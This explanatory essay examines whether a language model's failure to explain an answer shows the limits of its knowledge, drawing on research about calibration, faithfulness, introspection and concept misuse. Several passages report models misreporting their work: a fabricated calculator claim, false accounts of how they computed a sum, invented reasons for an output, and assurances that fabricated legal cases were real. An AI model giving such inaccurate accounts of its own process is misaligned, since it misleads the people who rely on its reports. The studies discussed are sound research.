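# Whether a language model's inability to explain its answers indicates the limits of its knowledge

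## What explaining, knowing and knowing one's limits mean for a language model

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Their answers are often right, but the wrong ones read just as fluently, so people look for other ways to tell them apart. One is to check whether the model can explain its answer. A student who writes down the right result but cannot say why it is right may have copied it, and a listener infers that the student does not know the subject. Whether the same inference is sound for a language model depends on what counts as explaining, what counts as knowing, and how often a model that does know still explains badly.

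### Why people ask for explanations

With people, there is good reason to treat an inability to explain an answer as a sign of limited knowledge. People want doctors and pilots to have what Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, call robust competence, which is success that carries over to unfamiliar and difficult cases. Past performance is an awkward guide to it because a track record takes work to assemble, mostly covers routine cases, and can look the same for someone who has grasped a subject and someone who has memorised last year's exam. So people test for a cause of competence instead. On this account, a person who understands a domain has a mental model of how its parts depend on one another, and can use it to work out cases she has never met. Asking her for the principle behind an answer takes a minute and gives a fair indication of whether she has that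 model.

The ability to explain an answer is a fallible sign of understanding. Experts can be bad lecturers, and a chess grandmaster may have a real feel for a position that she cannot put into words. Queloz and Beckmann also list accurate prediction, success on hard cases, sensible answers to what-if questions, and errors that follow a pattern as signs of understanding. They write that these signs work because it is difficult, "at least for human agents", to show them consistently without understanding.

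People have to show what they understand to win trust, and have to teach it to others. Queloz and Beckmann think these demands push human understanding towards a few principles that fit into a conversation. Training a neural network purely for accurate prediction doesn't impose these demands, so they expect it to yield "opaque understanding", meaning strong prediction from something too complicated to communicate. The argument fits the prediction stage of training better than it fits finished chatbots, which developers also train to give explanations. But that further training also makes explanations weaker evidence of knowledge, since a system well practised in the style of explanation can produce it for an answer it has no grounds for.

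### Three things a model can explain

A model asked why 91 is not a prime number might write that 91 equals 7 times 13. This is a justification, which gives reasons why an answer is true. Anyone can check it without knowing anything about the model.

If asked how it arrived at the answer, the model might write that it tried dividing 91 by 2, 3 and 5 before 7. This is a process report, a claim about the model's own computation. Multiplying 7 by 13 doesn't check whether the report is true, because the model may have recalled "91 is not prime" from its training text without dividing at all. In that case, the report would be false even though its arithmetic is correct. Researchers call a process report faithful when it matches what produced the answer.

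A concept explanation states the definition or rule that an answer relies on. For example, a model asked what a prime number is might write that it is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself.

The question "Why did you answer no?" can ask for a justification of the answer or a report of what produced it. A model usually responds with a justification. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) makes this point in response to the common complaint that language models cannot explain themselves. It argues that the complaint takes explanation to mean a trace of the internal activations, the numbers a network computes to produce an output. People cannot explain themselves by that standard either, and they too misreport their reasons. It is fairer to ask for reasons that would make sense of the answer if they were true.

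A failed explanation could be evidence of different things, depending on whether the model was justifying its answer or describing how it reached it. A model that writes that 91 equals 3 times 31 has made a mistake about numbers, which is what the question was about. If it describes divisions it never performed, the mistake is about how it reached its answer, and its grasp of arithmetic may still be sound.

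### How explanations fail

An explanation fails when the model refuses to give it, when it is wrong, or when it conflicts with the answer or with another explanation from the same model. For example, a model contradicts itself if it defines primes correctly and then calls 91 prime, or if it factors 91 differently in two conversations. Contradictions are useful to look for because people can spot them without knowing the correct answer.

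Process reports need their own classification. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited the text that a model writes before it answers, adding a reason to leave out a particular item. They then asked the model why the item was missing. They classified the replies as disclosure of the planted reason, fabrication of a specific but false reason, or evasion, where the reply was too vague to name any cause. In most cases the models did not disclose the planted reason, and they typically fabricated one instead.

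When people take a failure to explain as a sign of ignorance, they assume that someone who does not know will visibly falter. Language models do sometimes refuse outright to explain their answers, but some of these refusals have little to do with ignorance. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gave six models from six developers 100 requests each that pressed for the reasoning behind an answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered but withheld its reasoning on 99 of them. The other five models did this in none of their 500 responses. The requests were designed to have no single correct answer, so a missing fact cannot account for the difference. The behavior looks specific to GPT-5 and is probably a product of its training.

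A poor explanation is the more common outcome when knowledge really is missing. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined pieces of real terms and names into more than 60,000 plausible inventions, such as "entermolecule chemistry", discarding any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Any explanation of such a term is therefore fabricated. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash failed to decline or deny in 6.3% of cases when asked whether the terms existed, and in 41.6% when asked what the same terms meant. The wording of the request made most of the difference. Asking what a term means presupposes that it has a meaning, and the model often accepted a presupposition that it would have rejected if asked directly. Six smaller models with public weights showed the same pattern on the full set, failing in 16.2% and 33.4% of cases. Jung and Gonen also checked 64 refusals by hand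 and found invented or incorrect claims about related matters in 11 of them.

*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes an earlier test in which mathematicians put ten questions from their own unpublished research to the best systems then available, including GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. The systems failed on nearly all ten. In these failures, they wrote long, well-typeset proofs that were wrong in substance, and never answered "I don't know".

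Newer results come from MathArena, an evaluation platform described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026). In one of its tests, models are asked to try to prove statements that recent papers have refuted. On the August 2026 edition, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did not claim a proof in any of its 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 of them and reported in the other 91 that it could not prove it. On a companion set of questions with definite answers, it marked all 13 of its wrong answers as guesses.

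So a current model can reliably report that it has no justification, but many still do not. MathArena gives three points for calling the statement false, two for admitting that a proof is missing or incomplete, and none for a claimed proof, so a model that always admitted it lacked a complete proof would score 66.7%. No model with public weights scores higher than that, and neither does Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 54.2% in August and 39.8% in October. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80.2% in October. Because nobody can prove a false statement, failing to produce a justification is the correct result in this test, and a sign that something is wrong with the claim rather than with the model.

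### What it means for a model to know something

A model's knowledge boundary separates the questions it has the knowledge to answer from those it does not. A wrong answer does not show which side a question falls on. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the question of which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model that fails to answer "Oasis" may never have learned the fact (an empty shelf), or it may have learned the fact but be unable to recall it when the question is asked this way (a lost key). In the second case, the same model may answer correctly when asked where Oasis first played.

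Calderon and colleagues tested whether models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and whether they knew them. They counted a fact as stored if the model, shown the source text up to the point where the fact appears, could either complete the sentence or answer a question in that context. They counted it as known only if the model passed four separate questions, two in each direction and in different wordings. A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable responses, out of eight, were right. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without first working through intermediate steps. Allowing such steps, which the field calls thinking, recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not directly recall. Wikipedia is about the best case for storage, since developers are likely to give it priority in training,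 so models presumably fail to store a larger share of obscure facts.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar view from training experiments. A model's most likely answer can be wrong even when the right one is among its unlikely outputs. Reinforcement learning that rewards the model's rare correct answers can make its recall reliable without adding new facts.

A survey, *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), puts these cases into a formal scheme. It represents a piece of knowledge as the set of all question-and-answer pairs that express it, and counts a pair as passed when the model gives the right answer a probability above some threshold. Four situations follow:

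- The model passes every wording that the researchers try.
- It fails some of those wordings, although a wording exists that it would pass. The fact is stored, but retrieval depends on the prompt.
- It fails every possible wording of something that people do know. This model never acquired the fact.
- The set of pairs is empty because no human knows the answer, so no model's output could verify it.

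The third situation is hard to establish because researchers can try only some of the possible wordings. A fact that the model has stored but cannot retrieve with a particular prompt is still within its knowledge boundary, so one failed answer or explanation does not show that the fact lies outside it.

### Calibration, ranking and abstention

Having knowledge and recognising its limits are different abilities. Calibration is a measure of how well a model recognises those limits. It is the match between confidence and accuracy, so answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The confidence may be verbal, meaning the model states it in words or as a number, or it may come from the probabilities the model computes for its own words.

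If a model states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers and gets 70 right, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 20 percentage points. Expected calibration error extends this comparison to answers with different confidence levels. To compute it, we group the answers into bins by confidence, find the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of answers. The example has only one occupied bin, so the error is 0.20. If the model gives another 100 answers at 60% confidence and gets 60 right, the new bin has no gap and the overall error falls to 0.10.

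AUROC instead measures the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. When the model states 90% on all 100 answers, every comparison is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. If it states 88% on the 30 wrong answers and 90% on the right ones, the AUROC rises to 1. The calibration error barely changes, because all the answers still fall in the bin from 80% to 90%, which has a gap of about 19 points. A model that states 70% on every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

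Confidence scores from real models can also separate right answers from wrong ones equally well but differ in calibration. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) scored trivia answers from Meta's Llama 2, a small, old model, in two ways. One method multiplied the probabilities of all the word-pieces in an answer, and the other took the smallest of them. Both reached an AUROC of 0.83, but their calibration errors were 0.42 and 0.26, respectively.

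Abstention means declining to answer, for instance by writing "I don't know". The simplest method is to answer only when confidence reaches a threshold. With the 88% and 90% scores above, a 90% threshold would keep every right answer and drop every wrong one, but no threshold helps when every score is 70%. Wen, Yao and colleagues, in *Know Your Limits* (2025), also count partial abstention, as when a model writes that it cannot answer and then suggests a possible answer. They say a system should abstain when the question has no good answer, when the model is not confident enough, or when answering would conflict with human values such as safety or privacy. Only low confidence bears on what this particular model knows, so quite a few refusals are not signs of ignorance.

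### How much a failed explanation should change an estimate

The everyday inference notices that the explanation failed and stops there. What it leaves out is how often explanations fail when the model does know. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts that comparison at the centre:

posterior odds of knowing = prior odds of knowing × P(explanation fails | knows) / P(explanation fails | does not know)

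The odds are the probability of knowing divided by the probability of not knowing, so an 80% chance of knowing is odds of 4 to 1. The vertical bar means "given that the model". If an explanation succeeds, the two success rates replace the failure rates. The figures below are invented to illustrate the rule, and each row starts from an 80% estimate that the model knows.

| Observation | Rate if the model knows | Rate if it does not | Ratio | New estimate |
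|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification fails | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 50% |
| Justification succeeds | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | about 86% |
| Process report fails | 90% | 95% | about 0.95 | about 79% |

In the top row, out of 100 questions, the model knows the answers to 80 and fails to justify 8 of those. It does not know the answers to the other 20 and fails to justify 8 of those as well. Half of the 16 failures therefore come from questions the model knows. A failed justification raises the chance that the model does not know the answer from 20% to 50%, which is evidence of ignorance but far from proof.

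A successful justification changes the estimate much less, because in this example a model without the knowledge writes an acceptable one 60% of the time. The failed process report barely changes it, because models that know the answer misreport their own workings nearly as often as models that don't. If GPT-5 withholds its reasoning 99% of the time whether or not it knows the answer, the ratio is 1 and a refusal gives no information about whether it knows.

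Real figures are hard to fill in because nobody can look up whether a model knows something. Experiments usually use correctness as a proxy for knowledge. Chen and colleagues say they do this because they cannot access the model's internal knowledge directly. This proxy is imperfect because a model may fail to recall a fact it has stored, or guess correctly without knowing the answer. For example, a model that answered "not prime" every time would be correct for 75 of the first 100 whole numbers without understanding any of them. Calderon and colleagues guard against lucky guesses by requiring success across several questions, and by treating a correct answer about a fact the model has apparently not stored as a possible educated guess.

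Lucky guesses also distort the ratio. If 10 of every 100 correct answers are guesses, then at the invented rates justifications fail for 9 of the 90 answers the model knows and 4 of the 10 it guessed. An experimenter who counts every correct answer as known therefore records a failure rate of 13% instead of 10%. With the 40% unchanged, the formula then gives a probability of about 57%, rather than 50%, that the model knows the answer, so the failed justification looks like weaker evidence of ignorance than it is.

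## Why a model can answer correctly and misreport how it did so

Checking a model's account of how it reached an answer requires knowing how it actually did so. Nobody can tell for most answers, but researchers have traced enough of the computation behind a few simple ones to compare it with what the model said.

### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. They built a substitute network of 30 million "features" that approximately reproduces the model's internal activity. Features are units that often respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 9. For a given answer, they graphed which features influenced which others. They then suppressed or swapped features in the real model to see whether its output changed as they predicted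 from the graph.

The model adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds another for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit by looking up the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

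When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, and it correctly justifies the answer, but it isn't how the model got there. The researchers traced the answer within the same conversation and found that the model had again used the two paths.

The model still seems to understand addition. The feature that looks up the last digit is also active in text that doesn't ask for a sum. In a list of references, it helped the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which amounts to adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year became 1998. The model uses the same skill for sums and citations, so it has more than a memorised answer, and its false explanation about carrying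 is not evidence against that skill.

A model may misreport how it reached a correct answer because it learns to explain and to calculate in different ways. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, which describe carrying. It learns to do the arithmetic itself as training adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The resulting method comes with no written description for the model to imitate, and nothing in training compares the model's explanation with its computation.

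### A calculation that left no trace

A false account of how a model reached its answer can also hide that the model lacks a skill. When Claude 3.5 Haiku needed the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of any real calculation in their graph of the model's internal steps, so the result was probably a guess. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model computing the square root of 64, as it had said in its written steps.

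In another version of the cosine problem, the user suggested a wrong final answer of 4, and the model worked backwards from it. Because its next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, it gave the cosine as 0.8. Whenever the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's written reasoning changed to reach the new one. Suggested answers did not change the model's result for the square root of 64.

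The explanations about carrying and about the calculator are equally fluent and both false, but only the calculator explanation came with a guessed answer. Readers have to check the answers to tell the two cases apart.

These cases show that a model can misreport its method, but not how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from tracing on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. They also can't rule out that the model did some computation on the cosine that their tools missed, such as leaning towards digits that are common among cosines.

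### An explanation as one more output

Sarkar (2024) argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that we should expect every language model to misreport how it produced its answers. When a user asks for an explanation of an earlier output, the model runs again and predicts a suitable text. An accurate explanation would have to draw on the training data, parameters or activations that produced the output. If the model has no access to these while it writes, its explanation cannot reflect them. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may improve the answer, but on this argument the explanation would still not be based on the process that produced the answer.

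Sarkar calls a model's explanations of its own answers "exoplanations" because they are outside the process they seem to describe. His example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. When they asked ChatGPT to verify the cases, it replied that the cases were real and could be found in legal databases. Sarkar thinks a model's arguments for and against its answer can still help a person judge that answer, so he would have chatbots offer them with a warning that they do not explain the model's behaviour.

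People also misreport their reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often answer such questions from shared ideas about what normally causes a choice, rather than by observing their own minds. A model that learns to explain from human text would pick up the same ideas, including the idea that people add numbers by carrying digits.

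The weak point in Sarkar's argument is the "if" clause. Most language models have attention layers, which pass information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. A model writing an explanation can therefore draw on internal representations it formed while answering, as well as on the words of the answer. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does so, and how well.

### Models that misjudge their own decisions

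One way to test a model's explanation is to ask what would have changed its answer. Suppose a model predicts heart disease for a patient and then explains that it would have predicted none if the patient's blood pressure had been 110. Researchers can change the blood pressure to 110, give the model the revised case in a new conversation, and check whether it predicts no heart disease.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models, the newest of which was OpenAI's o3. They used small datasets about income, house prices and heart disease, and first had each model classify every possible case. For income, that meant all 1,920 combinations of age and education. From these classifications, they could work out the smallest change that would flip any prediction.

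When asked for any change that would flip the prediction, the models succeeded 97% of the time on the income data, but they tended to overshoot. To push a house's price above $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models usually changed too little, and success on the income data fell to 36%. Across all models and datasets, the models found the exact smallest change 14.9% of the time when asked for it and 2.9% of the time when asked for any change that worked.

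When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed proposals failed under every wording, so erratic predictions don't explain most of these failures. The model was applying a fairly stable rule but could not identify the rule's cutoff. The test doesn't measure whether the rule is accurate, so a model could predict incomes very well and still do badly on it.

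A model that explains its mistakes articulately may also still have poor judgment. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" and asked them to match each answer to its author, aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal and hedged answer. After each attempt, Lee revealed the true ages and asked the model what had led it to its choices.

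Of the six models, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 most readily identified bias in its own reasoning. A form of the word "stereotype" appeared in 68 of its 114 explanations, and in the ones Lee read, it referred to the model's own reasoning. But when given no background about the texts, DeepSeek V4 matched only 23% of them correctly, compared with 33% for guessing, and stated an average confidence of 88%. It was both the least accurate and the most confident of the six. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 94% right at 67% confidence. Lee concludes that DeepSeek V4 was the most affected by the bias, even though it described the bias most fluently.

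This is a small study by one independent researcher, who used three texts and counted a single word stem. Accurate models also had fewer mistakes to admit, but that cannot fully explain the difference. GPT-4o (25% correct) and Grok 4.5 (35%) were nearly as inaccurate as DeepSeek V4, yet they used the word in only 2 of 114 and 5 of 113 explanations. The admissions probably reflect DeepSeek V4's style more than its error rate, since it also opened 108 of the 114 explanations by thanking the user.

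The diagnosis may well be right, since DeepSeek V4 attributed the teenager's text to an older writer in 90% of those trials. But anyone who saw the texts, the guesses and the true ages could have made the same diagnosis without seeing what went on inside the model.

### What explanations add to a prediction

The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from testing whether they help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions, a property researchers call simulatability. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reasoned in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a faithful explanation should help in this way because it should reveal what the model bases its decisions on.

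They tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions about matters such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. The questions in most pairs were real records that differed in at most two features. A second model saw the first question, the tested model's answer and the related question, and predicted how the tested model would answer it. It then predicted again with the explanation in view. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

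normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For instance, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% has a gain of 33%, because it adds 10 of a possible 30 points. The explanations of all 18 models helped, with gains of between 11.0% and 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy.

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whichever model wrote it, so the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. If the original still helps more, the tested model may have privileged access, meaning information about its own states that an outside observer with the same inputs and outputs would lack. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families, by between 1.7 and 4.3 points of normalised gain. A model might gain this advantage by rereading the reasoning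 it wrote before answering, but Google's Gemma 3 models, which write no such reasoning, also had an advantage, though it was the smallest.

The models' own explanations had only a small edge over other models' explanations. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with those from other models, which therefore provided about 88% of the benefit. In the other families, the figure was between 91% and 95%. Most of what these explanations convey seems to be good reasons for the answer, which another capable model can work out for itself.

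Some explanations were worse than none. Depending on the model, roughly 5–15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, explaining that it preferred not to intervene when the numbers were equal. But when the men and women switched places, it swerved into the men.

These gains are compatible with the poor results on self-generated counterfactuals. An explanation that mentions blood pressure helps a reader guess how the model will treat a patient with a lower reading, even if the model cannot identify the reading at which its prediction would flip. Simulatability is also a looser standard than strict faithfulness, which requires an explanation to match the process that produced the answer. A reader who believes Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carries the 1 will correctly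 predict that it answers 95, even though the model computes the sum differently.

### Training a model to describe its own workings

If models misreport how they reached their answers because training never compares their reports with their computation, training that makes this comparison should help. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. In one task, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and recorded whether Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, changed its answer when they removed the hint. In another, they replaced part of the model's internal activity while it read "Paris is the capital of" with activity from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded what it then predicted. They then trained copies of Qwen3-8B to predict these results and, for comparison, trained Llama 3.1 8B to do the same. The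 table shows how often each model's prediction about Qwen3-8B was exactly right.

| Task | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Llama 3.1 8B, trained | Qwen3-8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the hint | 8.9% | 58.1% | 83.4% |
| Effect of replacing internal activity | 5.0% | 54.1% | 64.0% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted that the hint made a difference in only 8.6% of cases, when it did in about half. This resembles what Hao and colleagues found when they inserted reasons into a model's reasoning and the model did not disclose them. Training removed most of the problem and helped Qwen3-8B more than it helped the outside model.

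The advantage seems to depend on having similar internals, not on being the same model. In a third task, explainers had to describe what individual features of Llama 3.1 8B respond to. The older Llama 3 8B did this about as well as Llama 3.1 8B, and the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions was a few points behind on most measures. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B did worse, although the gap narrowed after the researchers aligned its internal representations with those of the smaller model. Only the explaining copy went through training, so a slightly altered model was describing the original, which is not quite self-explanation.

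The arrangement is still useful for judging what a failed explanation shows, because the model being described stayed fixed. An untrained copy described it correctly 8.9% of the time and a trained copy 83.4%, so the process reports became far more accurate without any change in the knowledge behind the answers.

### Whether models can observe their own states

These advantages could come from a model observing its own states, or from something more ordinary. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less. A patient who reads her fever off a thermometer is not introspecting, because a bystander could read it too.

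Researchers asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are, was high or low. Regardless of the actual setting, the models nearly always answered "high" after being asked for a "crazy" sentence and "low" after being asked for a factual one. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same sentence.

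In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether a model could detect a concept added to its internal activity rather than to the text. Lindsey recorded the activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, then added this pattern to the model's activations in another conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models raised no false alarms.

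Another experiment bears on Sarkar's "if". Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply where it made no sense, and the model later described it as an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before the reply, the model described the word as intended. The visible text was the same both times, so the model's account of its earlier behaviour must have depended on earlier internal states. The model therefore had some access to the mechanism, but not much. Lindsey describes the ability as "highly unreliable and context-dependent" and warns that other details in the reports, such as how intense a thought felt, may be invented.

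In May 2026, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argued in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that such findings do not yet establish introspection in a strong sense, which they say requires two things. The first is privileged access, meaning that the model must not be able to work out the right report from its input. The second is what they call second-order computation, meaning that the model represents a fact about its own state and does not merely react to that state. A crude alarm that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal reading passed a threshold could detect injections reliably without monitoring itself in any interesting sense.

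Singh and colleagues tested the privileged access condition on experiments in which a model learns from examples to predict labels that researchers have derived from its own internal activity. Success at this task had seemed to show that the model could observe that activity. They first derived new labels from a classifier trained on shuffled data, so that the labels still described the model's activity but no longer followed the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy dropped almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. They also trained simple classifiers on the initial representations of the input words, before the model had processed them in context. On another version of the task, these classifiers did as well as the model or better, which showed that the input alone was enough to predict the labels.

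Injection meets the privileged access condition by design, so Singh and colleagues asked what the models were detecting. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but injected nothing into its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported these trials as injections too. Even when given a separate option for manipulation through the text, they could not reliably tell the two apart. They may only have detected that something was unusual. The researchers could not test Lindsey's Claude models, and they don't conclude that models are incapable of introspection. They think training could probably teach a model to make this distinction.

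Other work suggests that the signal inside models is stronger than their replies show. In *Latent Introspection*, a model denied in writing that anyone had injected a concept, although its internal activity clearly registered the injection. Giving it accurate information about how AI introspection works raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, with few extra false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces detection to a computation that is spread over many internal directions and appears only in the later stages of training. But it also describes this computation as anomaly detection, which fits the more modest reading by Singh and colleagues. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still treats privileged access as a hypothesis and reports evidence on both sides.

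### What a false account of method says about the subject

Whether models can introspect has little bearing on what we can infer about their knowledge of arithmetic or medicine. If models have no access to their workings, their reports of how they reached an answer will often be false whether or not they know the subject. If they have weak access that training can strengthen, a false report mainly shows that nobody has trained them to use it. On either view, models that know the answer and models that don't will misreport their methods at similar rates, so in the odds formula a false report barely changes the estimate of whether a model knows the answer. No one has measured both rates over a wide range of questions, so this conclusion rests on the traced cases and the training experiment by Li and colleagues.

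A model that is wrong about how it reached an answer may still have a usable sense of which questions it can answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, misdescribed how it added numbers, but it has an internal circuit that distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

It does matter when a model falsely claims to have used a calculator, searched a database or run code. These steps happen outside the network, so a log can confirm them. The claim also gives the reader a reason to trust an answer that the model could not produce unaided. If the log shows no such step, that reason disappears, and a cosine the model attributed to a calculator deserves no more trust than a guess.

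## Explaining a rule and applying it as separate abilities

Some language models state a rule correctly and then misapply it, while others reach right answers but state the rule badly or not at all. A model's explanation of a concept is therefore imperfect evidence of what it knows. It ought still to be better evidence than the model's description of how it added two numbers, because a definition or rule is about the subject itself rather than about the model.

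### Correct definitions, faulty use

GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then wrote lines that did not rhyme, and recognised this when asked. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) named this kind of failure after Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them.

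Their framework starts from the reason exams work on people. A concept such as the haiku sorts texts into valid and invalid ones. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each text x the value 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid), and f* is the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in only a few patterned ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables, for instance, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A keystone is a minimal set of questions, S, that exposes all of these human misunderstandings:

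if f is a human interpretation and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A keystone is a set of questions that a person could answer correctly only by understanding the concept, so a person who passes it must have the concept. This inference holds only for interpretations that a human could have. A model might interpret the concept in a way no human does, and then it can answer every keystone question correctly and still go wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding.

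The researchers measured this using definitions as the keystone. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. The researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. The models then had to apply the same concepts by classifying examples as true or false instances, generating examples under set constraints, and editing examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. The rates below cover only concepts that the model had defined correctly.

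| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The classification rate is twice the share of wrong answers. Guessing gets half of these questions right, so the researchers doubled the figure so that 1 would mean chance performance. They did not double the other two rates.

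Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the same tasks to people. In *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critic on the discussion forum LessWrong wishes they had, because students also memorise definitions they cannot apply. The critic also finds the doubling confusing, and mistakenly halves all three rates when only the classification rate needed it. The researchers do show selected mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but these examples don't establish how many of the failures were of that kind.

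Some of the tasks were hard for reasons that have little to do with the concept. One game theory task asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player can gain without another losing. Many people who can define the term would struggle to build such a table. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed all the game theory constructions but only 18% of those about psychological biases. In the bias classification task, three psychologists judged Reddit posts and the majority vote counted as correct, so a model could disagree with two of them and still understand a bias such as the sunk cost fallacy.

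Even taken at face value, the results make a correct definition very weak evidence that a model can use a concept. Each model generated one example per concept, and 60% of the examples that followed a correct definition were right. Since 94.2% of definitions were correct, the overall success rate would be 56.5% (94.2% of 60%) if the models failed on every concept they had defined wrongly. Learning that a definition was correct would therefore raise the estimated chance of success by at most 3.5 percentage points, from 56.5% to 60%. A test that models almost always pass can't do much to separate those that can use a concept from those that can't. A wrong definition might be far more informative, but the study contains only about 13 of them.

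### Whether the misunderstanding is consistent

A model that misapplies a concept may have a stable misconception or several conflicting notions of it. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write true and false examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate query whether its own example qualified. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 31%. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, contradicted itself 2% of the time, compared with 6.5% for DeepSeek-V3.

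This suggests that reasoning removes much of the inconsistency, and nearly all leading models now reason before they answer. But the problem may not have gone away entirely, because DeepSeek-R1 got 52% of its edits wrong, compared with 36% for DeepSeek-V3. In a further test, models that had answered an exam question correctly wrote related questions, answered them and graded the answers. Their grading contradicted their own work about 31% of the time, and o3-mini was no better than average. In one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that the great-grandchildren of two brothers are third cousins, then marked that answer wrong.

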